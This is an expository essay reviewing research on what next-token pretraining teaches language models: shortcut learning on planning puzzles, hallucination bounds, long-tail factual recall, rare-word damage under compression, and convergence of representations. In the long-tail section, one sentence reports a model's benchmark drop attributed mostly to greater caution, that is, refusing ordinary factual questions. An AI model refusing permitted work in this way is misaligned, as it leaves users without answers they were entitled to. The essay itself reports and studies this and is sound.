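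Bachmann and Nagarajan show this with the star puzzle on which Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer. During training, the model is given the correct first step, so it can complete the path by looking up one link at a time. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its trainer's reactions. When they started trained models on a randomly chosen arm, most followed it to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the destination.

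To get the first step right, the model has to trace the path back from the destination, and getting part of the way doesn't lower the loss. If each of five steps could use any of ten operations, only one of the 100,000 combinations would lower the loss. The models reached 100% accuracy on 200,000 training puzzles, but on new ones they did no better than picking an arm at random. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture.

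Writing the answer backwards, from the destination to the centre, made the puzzle learnable with the same objective, because each step then follows from the one before. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the earlier parts of the answer from the model, which forces it to plan the whole path. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but on most puzzles the models couldn't even fit the training data. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports 100% accuracy on a star puzzle for a model that learned to predict tokens in no fixed order, against about 50% for other methods.

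Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training could ever succeed. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to the optimisation of the next-token objective and argues that more data doesn't help. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats the question as open. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that small transformers can learn to find the next step through almost any graph if trained on well-chosen examples.

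### Objective, data format and written reasoning

Several of these failures shrink or disappear when the training text changes but the loss stays the same. The shortest-route model needed different routes, the language models needed sentences that left out the middle person, and the star puzzle needed its answers in reverse. The reversal problem also mostly belongs with these failures of data format and selection, since adding reversed copies of the text reduces it. This only partly defends goal-neutrality, because people's writing habits then determine which questions a model can answer about a fact it has seen.

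Other failures come from the objective itself. During next-token training, a model always receives the true text so far, which encourages step-by-step look-ups. Scoring mainly the next token would also explain why Othello models treat boards with the same legal moves alike. The failure on periodicity fits neither description, because changing what the model is given didn't help. Its cause may lie in the networks or in how training adjusts them.

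Next-token training can also produce exact rules. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions from five standard planning problems. They extracted rules from the trained models for what each action requires and what it changes. Ordinary planning software could use these rules to reach new goals from new starting points. The training data had an advantage over most text, though, because it marked which actions were impossible.

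The strongest evidence that language models learn general rules comes from mathematics. Current AI systems prove new theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they couldn't do that by repeating phrases from their training text. Whatever the small experiments show, pretraining on next-token prediction evidently doesn't prevent a system from learning and applying general rules.

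But these systems have had a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, and they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Written reasoning gets around several of the failures above because each intermediate result becomes part of the text that the next prediction can use. A model can recall that A is B, write it down, and then infer from the text that B is A. It can also trace a path back from the destination before it chooses the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite earlier results in which models learned otherwise unlearnable problems once the training text spelled out the steps before the answer.

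Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. Textbooks state its rules outright, and developers can check proofs automatically, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Models trained on taxi routes or planetary positions are given no description of the street map or of force. The proofs therefore don't show how much of the ability to use rules comes from pretraining alone, or whether a model would find rules that nobody had written down. A direct test would be to give a model that has had only pretraining the same problems, with and without room to write out its reasoning.

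## Which rare structure is learned late or not at all

A model that can learn general rules still learns some things later than others and some not at all. Researchers often call what it misses "the long tail", because a few facts get most of the mentions in text and a huge number get hardly any. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for rare entities, specialist expertise, languages with little text, and history with few traces online. It also notes that studies define and measure the long tail in incompatible ways.

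Rarity is only one reason why a model might miss something. The table separates four cases.

| Kind of structure | Example | Why a model may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and arbitrary | A minor official's birthday | Few documents give it, and nothing else implies it |
| Rare but derivable | Grammar applied to a word that hardly anyone uses | The rule is common, but the model has seldom seen this case |
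| Frequent but low-salience | How words are spelled, or a slight correlation between distant words | It is present in most text but changes the predicted probabilities very little |
| Computationally hard | The message behind a secure cipher | The text determines the answer, but finding it takes too much computation |

A critic of goal-neutrality can blame corpus frequencies and log loss when a model fails to learn a birthday or a spelling, but not when it fails to learn a cipher that no computer can break.

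### Facts that nothing else implies

Other people's birthdays don't help predict Adam Kalai's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They prove that errors of this kind follow from how many facts the training text gives only once. The argument rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing:

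1. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a very large corpus are the only ones about the person concerned.
2. The share of items seen once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text from the same source will therefore be about people whose birthdays the corpus never gives.
3. For these people, a predictor can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the possible dates.
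4. Log loss rewards a model for stating birthdays about as often as writers do. When the model generates text, it will therefore give birthdays for such people too, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

The error rate on birthdays is then at least 20%, apart from corrections that shrink as the corpus grows. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of this result for calibrated models. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, since a systematically overconfident model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. The lower bound does not apply to a system that can answer "I don't know", but such a system would be worse at predicting what people write.

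This limit comes from the data rather than from a bias in the objective, so it applies to every method of fitting the distribution of text. The forecast is also correct, because 1 in 365 is the right probability for each date if you don't know the answer. The probabilities don't mislead a user who looks at them, but a user who sees only one generated date will usually read a false date stated with confidence.

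A larger model may retain more of the facts in its corpus, but it can't recover facts that the corpus doesn't contain.

### How much scale helps with obscure facts

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) traces the measurement of this effect to 2023. That year, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned its subject, and Mallen and colleagues found that models' own memory was reliable only for popular subjects.

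Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked every reference against databases. A reference scored up to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. Results from 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters gave this curve:

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The curve accounts for 60% of the variation. Setting the score to 0.5 and solving for *S* gives the topic size at which a model gets about half marks.

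| Parameters | Works needed for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | About 240 million |
| 70 billion | About 220,000 |
| 405 billion | About 800 |

The study's best-covered topic, climate change, had 1.2 million works, while its smallest, preventing school dropout in rural areas, had 32. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the lower score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, about 30 times as many. Solving the published equation directly gives about 33 trillion, but both figures are far larger than any model they tested.

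The weakest models' failures follow a pattern. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models' correct references tended to be less famous. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The study can't show that frequency causes the difference, because Smith and colleagues counted scholarly works rather than mentions in the training text and could not vary the models' training data.

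*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reported a similar result after testing 201 models on 1,311 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Over the same period, models of a fixed size gained about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Developers have evidently found ways to make models of a given size reason better, but not to make them store more facts.

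On the most obscure tier, the median model got about 8% right and the best models of mid-2026 got 22 to 28%, though some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. Li sorted the questions into tiers according to which of six progressively larger models could answer them, so part of the link between size and success on the harder tiers comes from the design. Refusals also affect scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, down from 73.5% for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mostly to the later model's greater caution.

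Models don't learn every fact about a famous entity equally well. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding years. For entities with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the year 47% of the time. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened, so the year itself has to appear often enough for a model to learn it.

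Similar gaps appear in longer answers. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a Llama model's factual accuracy fell from 0.39 on popular rivers to 0.15 on obscure ones, and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters, but didn't fall on cars. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of popularity. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B wrote much less accurate biographies of rarely mentioned people.

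### Rare words in compressed models

A model can also store a rare fact less robustly than a common one. Developers often shrink trained models by rounding each parameter to a few bits so the models can run on ordinary computers. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 shrunken models on 429 rare English words, asking each model to use the words in sentences and to define them.

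At the harshest setting, about 2.6 bits per parameter instead of 16, definition accuracy fell by 20 to 67% in models with fewer than two billion parameters. Their ability to use the words usually fell much less. Granite-4.0-H-1B included the given word 89% of the time, down from 91%, but its definitions were correct 48% of the time, down from 84%. Given "dirge", a song of mourning, it wrote, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

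Rare words lost more than common words in all eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. Among the rare words, the rarest lost the most in six of the seven small models compared. Most models above about three billion parameters were nearly unaffected, although three models with three to four billion stopped producing usable text.

The average loss was a poor guide to the damage. Perplexity, which is the average log loss on a different scale, rose by 47.6% for the Granite model and by 44.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, whose definitions got only 3.6% worse. Comparing the two models by perplexity would not have revealed the difference in damage.

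Compression doesn't always harm rare knowledge more than common knowledge. Singh and colleagues mention a study of three models with eight to nine billion parameters in which compression reduced accuracy more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. The study measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, and Singh and colleagues also found models in this size range robust.

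### Looking for the concept inside the model

Another way to study rarity is to search a model's activations for the concept itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occur together in the training text of three open models. It then tested, for each kind of fact, whether a linear function could map a model's representation of one half to the other half. Once the average count for a kind of fact passed a threshold, such a function was very likely to exist, even early in pretraining. How often the model had seen the pair mattered more than how long training had run.

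Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Position* (2025) reports that a feature's frequency affects how reliably retraining the dictionary recovers it, and that the strength of this effect depends on the dictionary's size.

However, a feature missing from the dictionary isn't necessarily missing from the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. Dictionary training, like the model's own training, minimises an average error, so a dictionary with limited room tends to keep the most frequent features, which is the same bias it is supposed to measure in the model.

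### Common rules and rare words

A rare case of a common rule should be easier to learn than a birthday, since a model can learn the rule from more common cases. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "alters these dealerships" and "alters this dealerships". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They generated pairs for 67 patterns in English, in three sets that use common, rare and very rare words. The median word in the very rare set is about 160 times rarer than the median word in the common set.

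Very rare words made every sentence much less probable, but they lowered seven models' accuracy in choosing between the two sentences by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Most of the word combinations were probably also new to the models, since 86% of the pairs of related words in the very rare set never occur in a large reference corpus of American English.

The average change is small, but it combines large increases and decreases. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was grammatical. The table shows those results, averaged over six models.

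| Pattern | Accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun "herself" or "himself" refers to | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
| Which verbs can be passive | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
| Which verbs can do without an object | 87.0% | −14.4 points |
| Verb agreement despite a distracting noun in between | 82.3% | +5.0 points |
| Clauses with a gap in place of a distant subject | 75.5% | +7.3 points |

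The patterns that got worse require information about a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" doesn't take an object. The rule for passives is common, but whether a given verb takes an object is almost arbitrary. The patterns that improved depend on evidence visible in the sentence, such as a plural ending. White and Arase suggest that common words sometimes hurt performance on these patterns because they belong to familiar phrases that favor the wrong answer.

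People also do worse when the words are rare. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On patterns where models declined, the speakers couldn't decide on 16% of pairs with common words and 33% of pairs with very rare ones. When they could decide, they chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. The models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2 when the test included only pairs that at least two speakers agreed on.

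This gap didn't shrink steadily as models grew. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 1.6 points overall, while the 7-billion version lost 0.6. But the losses were small, so models evidently do apply general rules to rare words whenever the sentence contains the information needed to do so.

### The order in which skills appear

Models may simply learn rare skills late. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as learned at the first saved version of a model that answered at least 80% of its questions correctly. The models learned to copy a string first, followed by simple string operations, then extracting facts from a passage, then logic and basic world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps.

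The order was similar across models. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for two models trained on very different mixtures, one mostly ordinary language and the other with much more code.

The agreement depends on how one decides when a model has learned a task. When Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with the point at which a model reached half of its own best score, or 80% of it, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. They argue that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but fixed thresholds can make two models look more alike, because all the tasks a model never learned tie for last place in its order.

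The models usually learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts (54 of 76 comparisons). They learned it before one part in 19 comparisons and before both in three. This fits the view that when a model learns a skill depends on the skill's difficulty, given what the model already knows, as well as on its frequency. Since all these models learned by next-token prediction, the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of difficulty.

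### Frequent structure that barely affects the loss

Models usually scored zero throughout training on tasks that required writing a word backwards. Spelling is relevant to all text, but a model sees whole tokens and almost never needs to know their letters to predict the next one. In ten trials by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, pretraining taught the spelling well enough for a model to count the letters in several steps but not in one.

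Slight correlations have little effect on the loss for a different reason, which is that each use saves very little. Suppose some property of a document raises the chance of a word from 50% to 51%. Knowing the property saves about 0.0003 bits each time. If it applied to one token in ten, it would save about 29 million bits over a trillion tokens. That is less than the 80 million bits saved by the common fact in the earlier example, although the correlation applies 10,000 times as often.

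A learner also needs around 10,000 examples to tell 51% from 50%. A trillion tokens easily supplies that many, so a large model is limited by capacity and optimisation rather than noise. Testing this directly is hard, because researchers would first need a list of the slight correlations in web text. The best indirect evidence is probably that some models can name an author from a short passage, which depends on combining many weak habits of style. This suggests that scale helps models learn slight correlations.

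Language models have improved most at capturing dependence between distant words. Models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", and must be wrong at least half the time when "she" and "he" are equally likely. The data needed grows exponentially with the length of the window. Transformers can use much more of the preceding text, but they still learn short-range patterns before longer ones.

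### Answers that take too much computation

No model can break a secure cipher or recover a password from a secure hash, whatever its size, objective or training corpus. Kalai and colleagues include the cipher case in their theory, where a model can avoid errors only by answering "I don't know".

Most hard problems are less extreme. Three-step arithmetic came late in the models that Liu and colleagues tracked, but they can in principle do it if they can take more processing steps than a direct answer allows.

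### Reasoning, retrieval and synthetic text

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation, which helps with letter counting and long sums. It should help much less with recalling birthdays, since extra computation can't supply a fact the model hasn't stored. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode. Reasoning raised accuracy in 18 of them, and the average gain was 2.3 points, but it didn't help on the most obscure tier.

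On the tier just below, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Some facts were apparently in the model but missing from its direct answers. A test without reasoning can therefore understate what a model learned in pretraining.

Retrieval, which lets a model search documents before it answers, helps most with what the model remembers least well. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models in several languages on identifying which person, place or thing a name refers to. Keyword search raised a reasoning model's score by 1.7 points overall and by 12 points on rare entities. Without reasoning, irrelevant search results could make models less accurate on common entities by overriding answers they already had right. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Wikipedia results likewise made smaller models more accurate on obscure subjects in English.

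*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that its argument supports consulting a fact database when the model generates text, even one that developers build from the training data alone. Such a database would supply facts from the corpus that the model did not retain, but not facts missing from the corpus. Retrieval also means that what matters is determined by whoever decides what the search covers and how it ranks results, rather than by the training corpus.

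Synthetic text, written by a program or another model, works well for teaching structure that follows from rules. A program can produce any number of sums, reversed words or sentences with rare verbs, as long as somebody supplies the rules and a reliable dictionary. A model is a poor source of obscure facts. When Li had GPT-5 write questions, about 82% of them fell in the two easiest tiers regardless of the difficulty requested, because the model could only write questions about facts it had learned.

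### Reweighting the data

A developer can also make rare text count for more in training by duplicating it, sampling it more often or giving it more weight in the loss. In the earlier example of the two towns, raising the desert entries above about 2% of the corpus reversed which predictor training favored.

By a rough reading of Smith and colleagues' curve, a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 800 works on a topic to score 0.5. Rural dropout has 32, so the topic would need to be about 24 times as large. Adding that much text for a single topic would be easy if extra copies helped as much as new works, which the study didn't test. The researchers expect the largest gains for topics just below the point where recall becomes reliable, and they recommend retrieval for the very rarest.

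The same method can't work for every rare topic at once. Suppose narrow topics together make up 10% of a corpus. Making each of them 24 times as large would raise their combined share to 73% and reduce the share of everything else from 90% to 27%. A model of the same size would then lose some of what it had learned from common text.

Giving rare things more weight requires somebody to choose which ones deserve it. A rule such as "treat everything equally" doesn't avoid the choice, since equal weight for each document, each topic or each fact would give a different corpus. Reweighting doesn't make the objective neutral, but it replaces the implicit ranking in the corpus with an explicit one that people can examine. For example, a developer who gives rare drugs more weight than minor celebrities has to decide how much more, and a doctor can then argue that the figure is too low.

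## Whether different objectives and data lead to the same representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports a trend for neural networks to represent the world more similarly as they get better, even when some have learned only from photographs and others only from text. This would be surprising if each objective and dataset imposed its own goal, because models trained on different data with different losses should then represent the world differently.

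### The hypothesis and its proposed causes

Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks gradually recover what casts them. The idea resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns networks that researchers can already measure. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

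1. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each added task rules some out. They count next-token prediction as many tasks at once.
2. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, and different objectives may have similar best solutions.
3. Networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones.

The variety of tasks matters most for goal-neutrality because it would reduce the influence of any one goal. Extra capacity makes representations more alike only if the objectives share a best solution. Otherwise, a larger network gets closer to the best solution for its own objective.

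Huh and colleagues also work out where the convergence might end. They consider a contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. Its best representation gives two observations *a* and *b* the similarity

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ] + constant

If every event in the world produces exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for photographs and for sentences. A model trained on either would then learn the same similarities.

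But the formula depends on frequencies. Suppose two events each occur at 1% of moments and occur together at 0.5% of them. Ignoring the constant, their similarity is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. If writers mention each event in 1% of passages but both in only 0.1%, a learner trained on the text gets log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The proof rules out such reporting bias by assuming that observations lose no information.

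Huh and colleagues expect two models to align only as far as their inputs share information. They acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Measuring similarity

Two networks usually have different numbers of activations, and a given activation in one has no counterpart in the other. Researchers therefore compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs.

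Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how similarly a vision model and a language model represent a set of captioned photographs. Each photograph's neighbours are the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and each caption's neighbours are the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the fraction of the ten that match, averaged over all the pairs. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average, and identical ones would score 1.

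Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the similarities at once. Each model gives a table K with the similarity of every pair of inputs, adjusted so that its rows and columns average zero. Then

CKA = (sum of K₁ × K₂ over all entries) / √(sum of K₁² × sum of K₂²)

This works like a correlation between the two tables. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest to each other, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are.

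Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, measured by how much their nearest neighbours overlapped. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. But the highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

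### Re-tests with better controls

Later studies have questioned how much of the trend is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large models can score as similar by chance. Wider networks have higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair, so reported scores also tend to rise with depth.

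Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which caption went with which photograph and recomputing the score 200 times. They then counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

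Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a vision model and a language model may both pair a car with another vehicle because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, the vision model might match the car to one in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models or two language models was still between 0.35 and 0.62.

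When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the set grew. The models' representations therefore match on broad categories but differ in the details. Language models stronger than those in the original study also didn't continue its trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although they partly did on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

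*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the newest re-analysis, finds that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Looking for ten neighbours among more pictures is a stricter test, so some fall in the overlap is expected. The control was pairs of small Pythia language models that differed only in their random starting point. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the overlap within these pairs on the captions hardly changed, while the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

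Shi and colleagues also found that the shuffling test can remove a real trend in CKA. The layer with the highest chance score sets the threshold, even if the genuine match is in another layer. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. But that result depended on how they normalised the activations. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, a different standard normalisation changed a trend of 0.70 to −1.00. Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence on distances remains an open question.

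### Whether the objective or the data matters more

The training objective affects which models learn similar representations. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. Models tended to group by objective, such as matching pictures to captions or predicting labels, rather than by architecture or size. Models trained to match pictures to captions were the most alike. On ImageNet, a large set of varied photographs, many pairs of models classified objects well despite representing them differently.

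The study couldn't fully separate the objective from the data, because the only models trained on the largest datasets were those that matched pictures to captions. Shi and colleagues isolated the objective by training two learners with different contrastive losses on samples from the same small artificial world, where they could calculate the exact solution for each loss. With enough data, the two learners rank all the distances between inputs in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. The rankings matched in none of 96 pairs of runs with up to 268 million examples per run, and in 94 of 96 pairs with 17 billion.

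In this artificial world, the objective changes the distances in the representation but preserves their order. Real vision and language models differ by more than that. Allowing any order-preserving change of distances explained only about 0.1% more of their disagreement than a simple rescaling and shift did.

### Models that differ by a linear map

Even models with the same objective can differ in their coordinates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, trained separate joint-embedding models on different views of the same environment, for instance from different camera angles. The models shared no parameters or images during training. Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues showed both models some of the same scenes and fitted a matrix W such that

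representation in model 2 ≈ W × representation in model 1

The fit held on new scenes, even when the two views had almost no pixels in common. After being translated with W, a classifier trained on one model's representations worked on the other's without further training. For a network with 384 numbers per representation, W has about 147,000 entries, under 1% of the network's size.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by a freedom in the objective. If an encoder *f* and a predictor *p* reach zero loss, then for any invertible matrix A, so do

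*f*′(*x*) = A *f*(*x*) and *p*′(*z*) = A *p*(A⁻¹*z*)

The new encoder changes the coordinates, and the new predictor undoes the change, predicts, and redoes it. The loss therefore can't fix the coordinates.

The argument proves that a perfect solution stays perfect after a linear change, but not that every perfect solution can be reached this way. For example, a collapsed encoder also reaches zero loss, but no invertible map turns it into a useful one. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the argument.

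A flexible map can also exaggerate similarity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites an earlier proof that when a network has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes can't generally distinguish two networks. Testing W on scenes not used to fit it avoids this problem. But W can also magnify a feature that one model barely represents until it matches the other's, so two models related by W may contain the same information and still differ in which parts are easy to use.

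The experiment also kept the objective fixed. Models trained with the same recipe on different views learned similar representations, but how similar depended on the recipe. On ImageNet, separately trained joint-embedding models matched each other better after a linear map than reconstruction or contrastive models did.

### Models of matter and galaxies

Data from physics and chemistry offer a better test, because writers' habits influence them less. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some models read a molecule as a string of characters and others as atoms in space, yet the representations of these two groups overlapped more than those of vision and language models do. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately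 had representations more similar to the best model's.

For familiar materials, models with different architectures trained on the same dataset had more similar representations than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. The best model's training data also included the materials Edamadaka and colleagues used to compare the models, so some of the apparent convergence may come from shared data.

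Nearly all the models performed poorly on large molecules unlike anything most of them had been trained on. By measures of overall structure, their representations of these molecules were more alike than their representations of familiar materials, but their local neighbourhoods agreed less. Edamadaka and colleagues think the models shared an incomplete representation that lacked important chemical information.

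Astronomers can check agreement against known physical quantities. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) gave 36 pretrained models observations of the same galaxies from different telescopes. In all 139 comparisons, the two views had more neighbours in common than expected by chance, but larger models didn't agree more.

The researchers then fitted a linear predictor of redshift (the stretching of a galaxy's light, which astronomers use to estimate distance) to the representations of one telescope's images. On new images from the same telescope, it explained about half the variation in redshift (an average R² of 0.50). On the other telescope's images, its median R² was −1.43, much worse than always guessing the average redshift. The predictor failed on the other telescope's images for all 31 models, although the neighbourhoods matched in all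 of them.

This doesn't contradict *Social-JEPA*, because Zhang and colleagues translated between the models before moving a classifier across, whereas Duraphe and colleagues deliberately didn't. But it shows that two representations can group the same galaxies similarly while storing a physical quantity differently.

### Agreement without neutrality

Two models trained only on player A's records of the pixel game would both learn to divide the board into top and bottom halves, and neither would learn player B's division into rim and middle. They could agree perfectly despite having different architectures and random starting points, because player A's goal shaped the records they both learned from.

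Photographs and text have a similar common source, because people choose what to photograph and often post the picture with words about the same subject. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement they found is to be expected given overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want systems that reason as people do, which may push models towards human-like representations. Neither influence explains the models of matter, but chemists still chose which structures to simulate.

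The similarity measures also give little weight to rare features. In CKA, a direction's weight grows with the square of its variance. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 10, and each also has ten directions of its own with a variance of 1, unrelated to the other model's. Their CKA is 100/110, or 0.91, although they share only one of their eleven directions. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where three directions carried 80% of the CKA weight. The correlation between the models' distance rankings was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all directions.

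A feature present in half the inputs has about 250 times the variance of an equally strong one present in one input in 1,000, so the common feature gets more than 60,000 times the weight in CKA. Neighbour overlap avoids this weighting, but a test set of 1,024 pictures is unlikely to include anything that occurs once in a million. Two models can therefore score high on either measure even if they have learned quite different rare facts.

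Two models can also be alike because they leave out the same things. If two weather predictors both learn only about the coast, they will give the same wrong forecasts for the desert. The chemistry models did something similar on unfamiliar molecules. To find out whether two models share an omission, researchers have to test both on questions that neither training set favoured and compare the answers with the truth.

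### Whether physics itself depends on observers

Even models trained on every measurement ever made might agree only because people chose what to measure and how. Human choices also enter physics, which looks like the best place to find structure that doesn't depend on them. To get from molecules to entropy, physicists use coarse-graining, which means they treat many arrangements of molecules as the same state, and they have to choose which arrangements to group.

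Suppose a partition separates two kinds of argon that most chemists can't tell apart. When someone removes the partition, those chemists see no change and calculate no rise in entropy. A chemist who can tell the two kinds apart sees them mix and calculates a rise, and could have used the mixing to do some work.

To explain why entropy rises over time, physicists also assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which the laws of motion don't imply. And the equations that connect theories at different scales often break down at the limit where one theory should turn into the other. According to this objection to convergence, physics is a patchwork of theories, each suited to its own scale, and more data wouldn't necessarily lead a model to a single description of the world.

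The best reply is that observers choose the grouping but the world determines whether it is useful, as in Wentworth's example of the gas. The two chemists also don't contradict each other, because one description is a coarser version of the other, and anyone with the right equipment can use the finer one. This supports Wentworth's claim that capable observers can come to share abstractions, but it also means that what they share depends on what they can detect and how much they have learned.

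*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests reading the hypothesis more modestly, as a claim that models converge on the structure that generates their observations, and not as a claim about a single underlying reality. For a text predictor, that structure includes the people who wrote the text.

### Separating the world from the corpus

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, came close to the experiment that would settle whether different objectives and data lead to the same representation. Park trained transformers by next-token prediction on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The cities' coordinates were the world to be learned, but the models saw only the cities' code names and the answers.

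Models that were each trained on a single kind of question represented the same cities in different shapes. Distance questions produced thread-like arrangements, and angle questions produced a flat sheet. Models trained on two or three kinds had much more similar representations, with a CKA of about 0.85 in several layers, even when they had no kind of question in common. This supports the idea that training on a variety of tasks makes representations converge.

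Agreement between representations still didn't mean that a model could use new facts for every purpose. Park took a model trained on all seven kinds of question and taught it about 100 invented cities. When the model learned the cities through angle questions, it could also answer the other kinds of question about them, but when it learned them through distance questions, it could answer only distance questions about them.

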